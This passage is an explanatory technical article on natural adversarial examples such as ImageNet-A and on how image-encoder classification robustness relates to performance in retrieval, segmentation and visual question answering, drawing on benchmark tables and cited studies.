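# Natural adversarial robustness of image encoders beyond classification: retrieval, question answering and other tasks

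## Natural adversarial examples and what an image encoder does

A natural adversarial example is an ordinary image that people recognize easily but computer vision models get wrong, even though nobody altered it to deceive them. For example, people immediately recognize a swimming American alligator. When Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) ran pictures of one through image classifiers in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the predicted labels included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, and changed from one frame to the next.

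Researchers have mostly counted these mistakes in classification, where a model assigns one label to a whole picture. But the same image encoder, the part of a classifier that processes the pixels, may now be used in a photo search engine, a tool that outlines objects and a system that answers questions about pictures. An error in the encoder's output can affect all of these systems, depending on what each one uses from it.

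### What an image encoder produces

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into numerical features for other components to use. Most current encoders are vision transformers. They cut the image into small square patches, turn each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and combine information across the vectors over many layers. They output patch features, one vector per region, and usually also an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole image.

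Training an encoder is expensive, so developers train one and reuse it. They often freeze its weights and train a small new component on its output. *DINOv3* (2026) presents a single frozen encoder, trained on images without captions, as a base for many tasks.

The best-known encoder that did learn from captions is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two halves, as *Generative Models* (2026) sets out: an image encoder and a text encoder, whose embeddings share one space so that a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence. Training is contrastive. Each step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity s<sub>ij</sub> between every image i and every caption j. The loss is

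$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ is a scaling constant. The left-hand term rewards the model for picking the right caption for each image, and the right-hand term for picking the right image for each caption. The only teaching signal is which caption belongs to which picture.

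An encoder trained this way can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {object}", embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's. Retrieval compares text and image embeddings in the same way. A search engine embeds the query and ranks every stored image by its similarity to the query. The usual metric for retrieval is recall@k, the share of searches whose correct item appears among the first k results.

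Other tasks require locating objects in an image. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to an object, detection draws a box around it, and both use patch features. In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes an image and a question about it and answers in words. Most current VQA systems are generative multimodal models, in which a language model writes the answer using features from an image encoder.

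Contrastive training suits some of these tasks better than others. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) associates it with zero-shot classification and retrieval, caption-writing objectives with language-model use, and spatial self-supervised training with detection. However, the paper also argues that a good contrastive encoder holds features for all of these tasks somewhere in its layers. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) explains that contrastive training suits zero-shot classification because the test scores matching image-text pairs against mismatched ones, which is what contrastive training optimises. LeVLJEPA's own method trains without mismatched pairs and trails CLIP on this test.

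### Attacks, corruptions and shifts

The word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks, where it described an input someone designed to make a model err. Most of that research concerns pixel-perturbation attacks, in which the attacker computes a small change to the image's pixels that flips the model's prediction, often using the model itself as a guide. For example, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran attacks that could change each pixel by at most 2 steps on a 255-step scale.

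Image corruptions involve no attacker. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which corrupts the test photographs of ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class classification dataset. *RobustART* (2021) lists 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity.

Distribution shift, the broadest term, covers any difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone edited them to test robustness. A natural shift need not be adversarial. For example, models lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure with new photographs, even though nobody chose those photographs for being difficult.

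Natural adversarial examples are naturally shifted images selected because models fail on them. Researchers find them through adversarial filtering, in which they collect many items, run one or more chosen models on them, and keep only the items the models get wrong. They do not alter the pixels. An image is adversarial only relative to some model, so it may be easy for another.

Defences against one kind of difficulty rarely work against another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers. For those with extra data or special training, they calculated how far each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 exceeded the level predicted from its standard ImageNet accuracy. This surplus correlated weakly with robustness to corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with robustness to pixel attacks (−0.05).

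### The construction of ImageNet-A

The standard collection of natural adversarial examples is ImageNet-A, by Hendrycks and colleagues. They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing one with another would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is worse than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes, classes that overlap ("bee" and "honeycomb"), common backdrops ("valley") and things that have changed much since 2012 ("iPod").

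Next they downloaded pictures for each class, using labels and tags supplied by users. The animal pictures came largely from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings, and the object pictures from Flickr, with DuckDuckGo as a further source. ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because the filter would have left no pictures for some classes.

The filter used two classifiers built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that the group chose because it was widely used. One had further training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet model with its outputs restricted to those classes. The group ran both on ten crops of every picture and removed the picture if either model classified any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. The remaining images are therefore ones on which the models were badly wrong.

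Certain confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far too common, so the group made a shortlist with each confusion appearing at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months checking it by hand, keeping clear pictures that showed only one class. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images.

The dragonfly images show how severe this selection was. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 of them, of which 8,925 survived the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 made the shortlist and 80 entered the dataset. That is about one in a thousand, although the group could have added hundreds more with more time. A score on ImageNet-A therefore does not estimate how often a model fails on photographs in general. The group put human accuracy at roughly 90%, based on its own graduate students.

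Models not used in the filtering also failed. Standard classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, DenseNet-121 2.16% and the deeper ResNet-152 6.05%; random guessing would score 0.5%. Training a ResNet-50 to resist pixel attacks did not help (1.68%). Training on distorted or blended copies of images added about five points at best, and pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many pictures, raised the ResNet-50 to 11.41%. Newer architectures scored higher, with Res2Net-152 reaching 22.4% and DeiT-base, a vision transformer from late 2020, reaching 28.2%.

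Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and suspected that the models failed because they relied on colour, texture and background. Classifiers seemed to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Heatmaps of a few images support this explanation, but it remains an impression because nobody counted how many of the 7,500 failures have such a cause.

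### Scores since then

CLIP did far better than the early networks, for more than one reason. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with classifiers of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, CLIP scored 22.75% on ImageNet-A against 0.81% for the supervised model, even though it scored much lower on ordinary ImageNet (59.85% against 76.13%). With a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, CLIP had no advantage on ImageNet-A, scoring 49.39% against 50.64% for the supervised model.

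The largest Perception Encoder, a contrastive encoder from Meta, then reached 92.6% zero-shot in April 2025. Bolya and colleagues list Google's SigLIP2 at 90.5%, and two older Google models, CoCa and LiT-22B, at just over 90%. The best scores have changed little since. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, report 88.9% for a new Meta encoder, using a linear probe, a single layer that learns to classify from frozen features. In *IronViT* (2026), a comparison from September, members of the Perception Encoder and SigLIP2 families still have the best zero-shot averages over ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, including ImageNet-A.

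| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Type of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | supervised | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | supervised | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 49.39% | zero-shot | Wang and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | 86.9% | linear probe | Mishra and colleagues |
| Xray | 88.9% | linear probe | Mishra and colleagues |
| SigLIP2, largest | 90.5% | zero-shot | Bolya and colleagues |
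| Perception Encoder, largest | 92.6% | zero-shot | Bolya and colleagues |

The rise is real progress in recognition. Nearly every classifier once failed on these pictures, and the best encoders now name them about as well as the graduate students did. The largest Perception Encoder scores higher here than on ordinary ImageNet (85.4%), probably because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, which are easy to tell apart, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of them similar. Small encoders do much worse and still miss many of these pictures. The smallest Perception Encoder, with about 90 million parameters and a lower input resolution, gets 62.4%, and the SigLIP2 model of the same size gets 55.0%.

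Part of ImageNet-A's early difficulty was specific to ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that once a model passes ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, each further point there brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Filtering against a current encoder would presumably turn up new failures, and perhaps new wrong labels, since *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) links selecting images that models get wrong with label errors.

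ImageNet-A is now also used to guide model development. Bolya and colleagues adjusted their training recipe while tracking average performance on six benchmarks, including ImageNet-A, which can raise the ImageNet-A score even if the training data contains no test images. Some test images may be in the training data anyway, because ImageNet-A's pictures came from the kind of public websites that training sets draw on. Wang and colleagues attribute part of CLIP's robustness under natural distribution shifts to overlap between its training data and the test sets.

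Scores from different papers also can't be safely compared. Under MMEB, a benchmark for multimodal embeddings, an Xray encoder of the same design as the one with 88.9% scores 68.6%, and the best rival of similar size scores 53.1%. All of these figures concern naming. In the same work, Mishra and colleagues found that a mid-sized Perception Encoder beat theirs at finding captions for images in COCO, a public dataset (recall@1 of 75.9% against 73.21%), but lost to it on Facebook posts (49.39% against 52.06%). Their encoder was trained on Facebook and Instagram data, so the second test was not neutral, but the ranking of the two models did depend on the dataset.

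### Misleading text and generated pictures

Some researchers use "natural adversarial" more broadly. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) apply it to ImageNet-A and two other kinds of image.

In typographic interference, misleading text in an image draws the model's answer towards the words, as when a cat carries a label reading "dog". CLIP is prone to this because parts of the network respond to both pictures of a concept and its written name. Jia and colleagues use RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with wrong names physically stuck on them, along with images that have wrong names added digitally. Wang and colleagues also added wrong names digitally and measured an average drop of 34.7% for CLIP. They classified these images as attacks, alongside pixel perturbations, but counted ImageNet-A as a natural shift.

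Both classifications have some merit. Words often appear in ordinary photographs, on shop signs, packaging and printed T-shirts, and a photograph of a sticker is unedited. But someone wrote the sticker to mislead. Digital overlays fail even the lenient test that Taori and colleagues set, because they modify an existing picture.

The other kind is an image generated from an optimised description. Jia and colleagues start with 20 short descriptions for each of ten animals and improve them over eight generations with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the wording. A description does well if the target classifier misclassifies a large share of its images and those images still resemble the intended animal. One example is "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". Images generated from the surviving descriptions fool the classifier more than 84% of the time.

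Such images are arguably natural because the words used to generate them are everyday ones, such as "foggy" and "humid", and nobody alters individual pixels. But no camera took the pictures, green dogs are not part of everyday life, and an algorithm searched for wording that would make a classifier fail, as an attack does. People approved every image in ImageNet-A by hand, whereas the check that a generated picture still shows the right animal is a similarity score from CLIP, one of the models under test.

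## How each task uses the encoder's output, and why a robust classifier can fail elsewhere

ImageNet-A tests one use of an encoder, choosing a label for a picture. Search, segmentation and question answering use the encoder's output differently, and each can fail in its own way.

| Task | Encoder output | How the system decides | What competes with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Image embedding | Picks the label most similar to the image | Other labels for the same image |
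| Text-to-image retrieval | Embeddings of all stored images | Sorts the images by similarity to the query | Other images for the same query |
| Segmentation | Patch features | Scores each patch for each class or requested object | Other classes at the same place |
| VQA | Patch features, through a connector | A language model writes an answer | Other answers to the same question |

### Classification compares labels, retrieval compares images

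With s(x, k) as the cosine similarity between image x and label k, a zero-shot classifier's prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\, s(x,k)$$

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes zero-shot classification as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. These weights, one vector per label, stay the same for every image.

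In retrieval, the query stays the same and the images compete. For a query q, the position of the correct image x in the results is

$$\text{rank}(x)=1+\#\{x' : s(x',q)>s(x,q)\}$$

that is, one plus the number of other images with a higher score.

Suppose a photo collection contains one picture of a unicycle, and CLIP gives it a similarity score of 0.30 with "a photo of a unicycle" and 0.24 with the next-best label, "a photo of a bicycle". A score as low as 0.30 is normal for a good match, because CLIP's training rewards the right pair for scoring above the wrong ones, even if its score is far from 1. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found that CLIP similarities ran from 0.70 to 0.90 between two texts or two images but were far lower between a text and an image, without a corresponding loss of accuracy.

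Now suppose the photographer had stood directly above the unicycle, and that this hard viewpoint lowers the score for the right label to 0.26. The classifier still picks "unicycle", because "bicycle" scores only 0.24, so accuracy is unchanged. But the classifier's margin is smaller. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, according to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), so the odds of unicycle over bicycle drop from about 400 to 1 (e<sup>6</sup>) to about 7 to 1 (e<sup>2</sup>).

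The search engine does worse if the collection also holds seven pictures of bicycles that score between 0.26 and 0.30 with the unicycle query. The unicycle came first when it scored 0.30, but at 0.26 it comes eighth. The search then fails at recall@1 and recall@5, although it still succeeds at recall@10. If each bicycle picture scores 0.33 with "bicycle", the classifier still labels all eight pictures correctly.

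This can happen because classification only compares an image's scores with one another. If the hard viewpoint had lowered both of the unicycle's scores by 0.04, to 0.26 and 0.20, the classifier's odds would not have changed, but the picture would still have dropped to eighth place. Retrieval also gets harder as the collection grows, while ImageNet-A always has 200 labels. If one unrelated image in a thousand outscores the right one, about ten do so in a collection of 10,000 and about a thousand in a collection of a million.

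An image can also be misclassified but still retrieved correctly. If it scores 0.30 with its right label and 0.31 with a wrong one, the classifier picks the wrong label. A search for the right label still returns the image first if no other image scores above 0.30 with that label.

### Segmentation and question answering use patch features

The simplest way to segment an image with CLIP is to classify each patch separately by matching its feature to the label texts. Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) tried this in *SCLIP* with a ViT-B/16 encoder, which divides a small image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. CLIP classifies over 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but it scored 3.1% mIoU on ADE20k, a standard segmentation dataset on which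 supervised models often reach about 40%. In one picture of a flamingo in water, CLIP found the right categories, which would be enough to list the picture's contents, but it labelled the bird as water and the water as bird.

Wang, Mei and Yuille traced the problem to attention, the operation by which a vision transformer mixes information between patches. CLIP is trained to produce one vector per image, which encourages the last layer to spread information about the whole image to every patch, leaving little in each patch's features that is specific to its location. They changed the last layer so that each patch drew mainly on itself and similar patches, reusing the existing weights without any training. Average mIoU over eight benchmarks rose from 14.1% to 38.2%. This suggests that the network already contained much of the information about location, but the standard output obscured it.

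Other segmentation systems train a decoder. *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that both answers questions and outlines objects. Its language model produces a vector q for the requested object, and the decoder gives each patch p the score

$$z_p=\frac{q^{\top} f_p}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where f<sub>p</sub> is the patch's processed feature and d is the length of the vectors. The decoder then enlarges the grid of scores into a mask. Errors in a few patches along an object's edge spoil the outline, even if the embedding of the whole image barely changes.

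In VQA, patch features have to pass through a connector, which converts them into vectors that a language model can use alongside words. An early and influential system, LLaVA, used a single trained matrix for this, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, explain. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole pipeline as

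$$Z=P(E(x)),\qquad p(a\mid x,q)=f\big(a\mid [Z;\,\mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

Here E is the encoder, P is the connector and f is the language model. The language model takes the converted patches Z, followed by the embedded question, and assigns a probability to each answer a. Lee and colleagues trained only the connector. In most current models, the encoder and the language model are trained together, so the encoder in a VQA system may differ from the version tested as a classifier.

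Each part of this pipeline can cause errors. Xiaomi's model merges neighbouring patches before passing them to the language model, which discards fine detail, so its mask decoder uses the unmerged patches. The language model also matters. On questions about which surfaces reflect more light, Lee and colleagues' 743-billion-parameter model scored 28.4% with the image and about 42% without it. A much smaller language model, joined to the same encoder by its own connector, scored 41.0% with the image.

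Developers also choose which layer of the encoder to use. Bolya and colleagues connected a language model to different layers of their largest encoder, which has 50. On questions about documents, charts and diagrams, the average score was 56.6 with features from the last layer and 65.9 with features from layer 47. On general questions about pictures, the average scores were almost the same (76.5 and 76.6). A zero-shot score on ImageNet-A comes from the last layer's output, which a VQA system built on layer 47 does not use.

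### Two images with the same features

If an encoder gives two images exactly the same features, no decoder can distinguish them, not even a larger language model. Suppose the question is "Is the dog facing left or right?" and the correct answer is different for each image. A deterministic system will give the same answer for both, so it will get at most one right. If the test gives credit only when both answers are correct, the system scores zero on the pair.

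A system that answers at random can do a little better. If it answers "left" with probability p, independently each time, its chance of getting both right is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 25%.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this reasoning to find faults in CLIP's text encoder. They searched for sentences with different meanings but similar embeddings, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". They then had a language model describe the patterns and generated new pairs from the descriptions. Image generators made errors on 80% of these pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) later applied the idea to pairs of images.

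These searches look for similar embeddings, but the proof requires identical ones. Everything else the answering system receives, including the patch features, must also be identical. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, showed how much this matters. They used pairs of photographs that differ only in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate, and asked models to choose the right caption for each.

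| Model, same frozen CLIP encoder | Single images correct | Both images correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, comparing embeddings | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, using patch features | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Random choice | 50% | 25% |

CLIP does about as well as a system that gives both images in a pair the same caption, which would get exactly 50% of single images and 0% of pairs right. LLaVA's results show that the encoder still preserves the difference between left and right, though CLIP's matching scores alone might suggest otherwise.

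Li and colleagues then retrained LLaVA with only the encoder's whole-image vector as input. It got 8.7% of pairs right, against 68.9% for a version trained the same way on patch features. This is good evidence that the detail was in the patches, although failing to extract it from the whole-image vector doesn't prove it was absent there. Patch features were not the whole explanation, because a CLIP-style matcher trained on them with added position information reached only 22.3%, still below chance. They also found that letting the question influence how the model weights patches helped.

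### Invariance and detail

A feature is invariant to something if it stays the same when that thing changes. A classifier needs invariance to viewpoint to recognize an alligator from an unusual angle. The label "dog" also stays the same whichever way the dog faces, wherever it is in the picture and however many other dogs there are. Training on labels therefore doesn't reward an encoder for keeping information about orientation, position or count, and may reward it for discarding that information.

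A classifier can discard information that is irrelevant to its labels without losing accuracy. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) describes a digit classifier whose features became steadily less informative about irrelevant variation while keeping all the information about the digit. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the task. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car's camera, which may need to detect that its lens is dirty and the image blurred, although most training treats blur as noise. *Visual Representations* (2014) argues that if nobody knows what the task will be, the only optimal representation is one that stores all the data, because the task might concern the value of a single pixel.

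Training an encoder to ignore mirroring can help with one task and hinder another. Bolya and colleagues flipped training images left to right, which teaches the encoder to match a picture and its mirror image to the same caption. This seems to have taught it to read mirrored text, although researchers usually expect flipping to hurt text reading. When Bolya's group mirrored a set of photographs containing text, their largest encoder's score at finding captions fell only from 78.8 to 78.7, while InternVL-C's fell from 72.3 to 67.8. The same training discourages the encoder from keeping the information needed to answer a question about which way a dog is facing, but these scores don't show whether the patch features still distinguish the two views.

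Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, measured the conflict directly. They froze ResNet-50 networks that had been trained in different ways, fitted simple models to their features and compared the results. They scored recognition by accuracy. For facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, they used R², the share of the variation in position that the model accounts for.

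| Training of the network | Object recognition (CIFAR10) | Flower recognition | Facial landmarks (300W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet labels | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Ignoring crops and flips | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Ignoring colour and blur | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The network trained on ImageNet's labels was the best at recognition but worse than an untrained network at locating parts of a face. The network trained to ignore colour was the best at the face task but no better than an untrained network on flowers, which often differ in colour. The networks are small by today's standards. The test also used one averaged vector per image, so patch features might have done better.

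Irrelevant detail in training images can make a network worse at later tasks that depend on that detail. In an experiment in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024), researchers pasted small objects onto photographs and trained networks to label only the photographs. These networks apparently learned to ignore the objects, and later did worse at recognizing them than networks trained on pictures without them.

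The conflict can also appear within a single training run. *DINOv3* reports that ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, while segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and, in the largest model, ended below its early level. Tracking only classification would have missed this decline. The patch features had become more like the embedding of the whole image and less specific to their own locations.

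The damage could largely be repaired. The DINOv3 team added Gram anchoring, which penalizes the model when the similarities between an image's patches drift from those in an earlier version of the model. The best variant raised the segmentation score on ADE20k from 50.3% to 55.7%, while ImageNet accuracy went from 88.2% to 88.0%. Ericsson and Gouk also did well on both kinds of task by joining the features of three differently trained networks, scoring 0.81 on flowers and 0.65 on facial landmarks. An encoder can therefore classify well and still keep detail if its training or design provides for both.

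An encoder that scores well on segmentation may still lack other kinds of detail. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that one form of Gram anchoring helped a smaller model match points between two views of a scene, but did little to help recover local appearance from its features. In a larger model, it improved the recovery of appearance but did not consistently improve matching.

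### When the label is wrong but the answer is right

Failure at classification does not necessarily lead to failure at other tasks either. Suppose a classifier calls a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. A system with the same encoder can still correctly answer "Is there a dog in the picture?", because the answer is yes for both breeds. The same is true of any other question that has the same answer under the wrong label as under the right one. Some questions, such as "What colour is the sofa behind the dog?", may not depend on the breed at all.

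Sometimes a classification error comes from the label's text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* notes that ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, and that "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog, although CLIP's text encoder could equally encode it as an athlete. Averaging over 80 differently worded templates raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points over a single template, without changing the image encoder. Some of the remaining errors presumably also come from wording, and those would not affect a VQA system that uses only the image encoder.

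*On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) sorted questions about charts by whether a CLIP-style encoder had matched the image and text correctly. LLaVA learned the correctly matched items more easily, but with more training it also steadily improved on the others. The researchers infer that LLaVA was using information that the matching test had missed, though better guessing from the wording of the questions could explain part of the gain.

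### What logic settles and what needs measurement

The unicycle example shows that retrieval can fail even when classification is correct, and the terrier example shows that a wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The examples show only that these outcomes are possible. How often they occur depends on two things that a list of right and wrong labels doesn't record: how far real viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting lower an image's scores, and how many close competitors a real collection contains.

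The proof applies only when two images produce identical patch features, which different photographs almost never do. If the features are merely similar, a decoder can in principle still tell the images apart, but only experiments can show whether it learns to. Testing is also needed to find out whether a given encoder has discarded count or orientation, as label training allows it to do.

Performance on these tasks can still be strongly correlated. More data or a larger network may improve classification, retrieval and question answering together, even though doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. The link is moderate for VQA. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between encoders' linear-probe accuracy and the average scores of the multimodal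 models built on them.

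## What classification results predict about other tasks

Classification results might predict performance on other tasks in two ways. An encoder that classifies ordinary pictures well may also do well at retrieval or question answering on ordinary pictures. An encoder that loses little classification accuracy on harder pictures may also lose little performance on other tasks when their pictures get harder.

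Evidence that classification results predict visual question answering (VQA) results on ordinary pictures isn't evidence that they do so on difficult ones. Suppose encoder A beats encoder B at both tasks on ordinary pictures. On photographs taken in fog, A could keep its lead at classification but lose it at VQA. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need scores for both tasks on both kinds of picture.

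### Classification accuracy and question answering

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a large test of the first link. They connected each of 70 encoders to each of three small language models, producing 210 multimodal models. The encoders included CLIP, SigLIP2, the DINO family and networks trained to reconstruct images.

The group kept every encoder frozen and trained all 210 models the same way. They first trained only the connector on about 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained the connector and the language model together on about 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. They averaged each model's scores on 11 benchmarks, which cover general questions, science, charts, documents, text in photographs, captions and whether a named object is present.

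They compared these averages with each encoder's accuracy under a linear probe, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of encoders and d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between encoder i's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

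| Predictor | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.484 | 0.568 | 0.593 |
| Nearest-neighbour classification | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.603 |
| Alignment probing | 0.569 | 0.634 | 0.670 |
| RAVEL | 0.820 | 0.897 | 0.833 |

The first two predictors measure classification. Alignment probing instead trains a simple mapping between the encoder's features and the language model's, and tests it on retrieval. RAVEL is the group's own measure.

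If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.484 means that, for two randomly chosen encoders, the better classifier also makes the better multimodal model about 67% of the time. The figure is about 71% for a correlation of 0.593 and 81% to 86% for RAVEL's correlations. Guessing would be right half the time. Classification accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out weak encoders but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

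RAVEL needs no training. For each of 1,000 captioned images, it finds the 100 other images that are most similar according to the encoder, and the 100 captions that are most similar to that image's caption according to the language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists.

A basic version of this method, which used one averaged vector per image, had a correlation of only 0.194. Rescaling the features so that a few directions did not dominate raised it to 0.782, and comparing images patch by patch raised it to 0.850. The group tested these choices on the same 210 models, so RAVEL may do somewhat worse on new ones.

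Linear probes are limited because they give an encoder the same score whichever language model it will work with. With Qwen2.5, a SigLIP2 encoder (ViT-L/16) averaged 54.5 at an input size of 512 pixels and 50.8 at 256, but with Qwen3 it averaged 39.2 at 512 and 49.1 at 256. A score that ignores the language model can't rank the two sizes correctly in both cases. However, the 39.2 may reflect a training run that went badly, since the same design at 384 pixels averaged 52.6 with Qwen3.

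Classification accuracy is also a weak predictor of how well an encoder reads text. DINOv3 does well on ImageNet-A, though that result may come from a larger version than the ViT-L that Yang and colleagues used. With Qwen2.5, their DINOv3 model averaged 36.9, far below the 49.8 of OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-L/14.

Scores for DINOv2, an earlier model also trained without captions, suggest one reason. With Qwen2.5, the largest DINOv2 encoder almost matched CLIP at judging whether a named object was present (88.8 against 89.2), but it scored 10.7 against CLIP's 32.6 on questions about text in photographs. Classifying an object seldom requires reading text, so a linear probe would probably not detect this difference.

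The study has several limits. All three language models have fewer than two billion parameters, and the encoders stayed frozen, unlike those in most current systems. Of the 70 encoders, 39 come from three families, and some differ only in input size. The linear probes ran with limited compute, so a full probe might predict better. The benchmarks include no sets of natural adversarial images, so the correlations concern only the first link.

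### Why another study found a closer link

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) found a correlation of 0.877 between ImageNet accuracy and performance on visual question answering (VQA). DataComp is a competition in which participants choose the images and captions used to train CLIP. At each of four scales, they all use the same code, architecture and computing budget, so only the training data differ.

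Its VQA test uses CLIP without a separate language model. A program combines the question with each candidate answer in a short text, and CLIP picks the text most similar to the image. Zero-shot classification works the same way, so the two scores should agree to some extent. CLIP also does poorly on this test, and a rank correlation among weak VQA systems may not hold for strong ones.

The choice of models matters too. Suppose a model's score on each task is the sum of a general quality that affects both tasks and a part specific to that task. If the two specific parts are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the scores is

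$$r=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2}$$

where σ<sub>Q</sub> is the standard deviation of general quality across the models and σ<sub>S</sub> is that of the task-specific part.

If general quality varies by 15 points and the specific part by 5, the correlation is 0.9. Adding encoders whose training favours one task over the other, so that the specific part also varies by 15 points, lowers the correlation to 0.5. The correlation is also 0.5 if the specific part still varies by 5 points but the models are similar enough that general quality varies by only 5.

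DataComp's models share a training method and range from very weak to strong, both of which raise a correlation. The small unfiltered baseline gets 2.5% on ImageNet, and the best large model gets 79.2%. Yang and colleagues used encoders trained in many different ways, and they saw directly how the pool of encoders affects prediction. Earlier measures that compare image and text features predicted well on moderately sized pools, but much less well once the group added more varied encoders.

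A small experiment by the company Nomic shows how much the extremes can contribute. In *Nomic Embed Vision*, Nussbaum, Duderstadt and Mulyar (2024) trained image encoders to match a frozen text encoder, starting from five different sets of weights. They tested each encoder on ImageNet and on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

| Starting weights | ImageNet, zero-shot | Flickr30k, mean recall@1 |
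|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.2% | 32.0% |
| AugReg, trained on labels | 57.6% | 46.8% |
| ViT RoPE, trained on labels | 61.3% | 47.4% |
| ViT, trained on labels | 62.6% | 45.0% |
| EVA02, trained without labels | 65.2% | 54.1% |

The rank correlation over all five rows is 0.7. Without the worst and best models it is −0.5, because the best ImageNet classifier of the remaining three is the worst at retrieval. Five models are far too few to estimate the true correlation, but including some very weak encoders can also raise the correlation in a larger pool.

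Averaging over tasks can also hide differences between them. Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average over their 38 evaluation tasks. Seven of those tasks are ImageNet and shifted versions of it, and most of the others are also classification tasks. Correlations with individual datasets varied widely and were sometimes negative. On five datasets, including tests of counting objects and judging distance, all the models scored close to chance, so there was almost no variation for ImageNet accuracy to predict.

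### Classification and retrieval can rank encoders differently

Nussbaum and colleagues also ran DataComp's evaluation on their finished model and two others. The shifted ImageNet score averages results on several ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-A. The retrieval score combines recall@1 on Flickr30k and COCO with a test of matching words to associated images.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet | Retrieval |
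|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v1.5 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 52.7 |
| Jina CLIP v1 | 59.1 | 46.4 | 60.4 |

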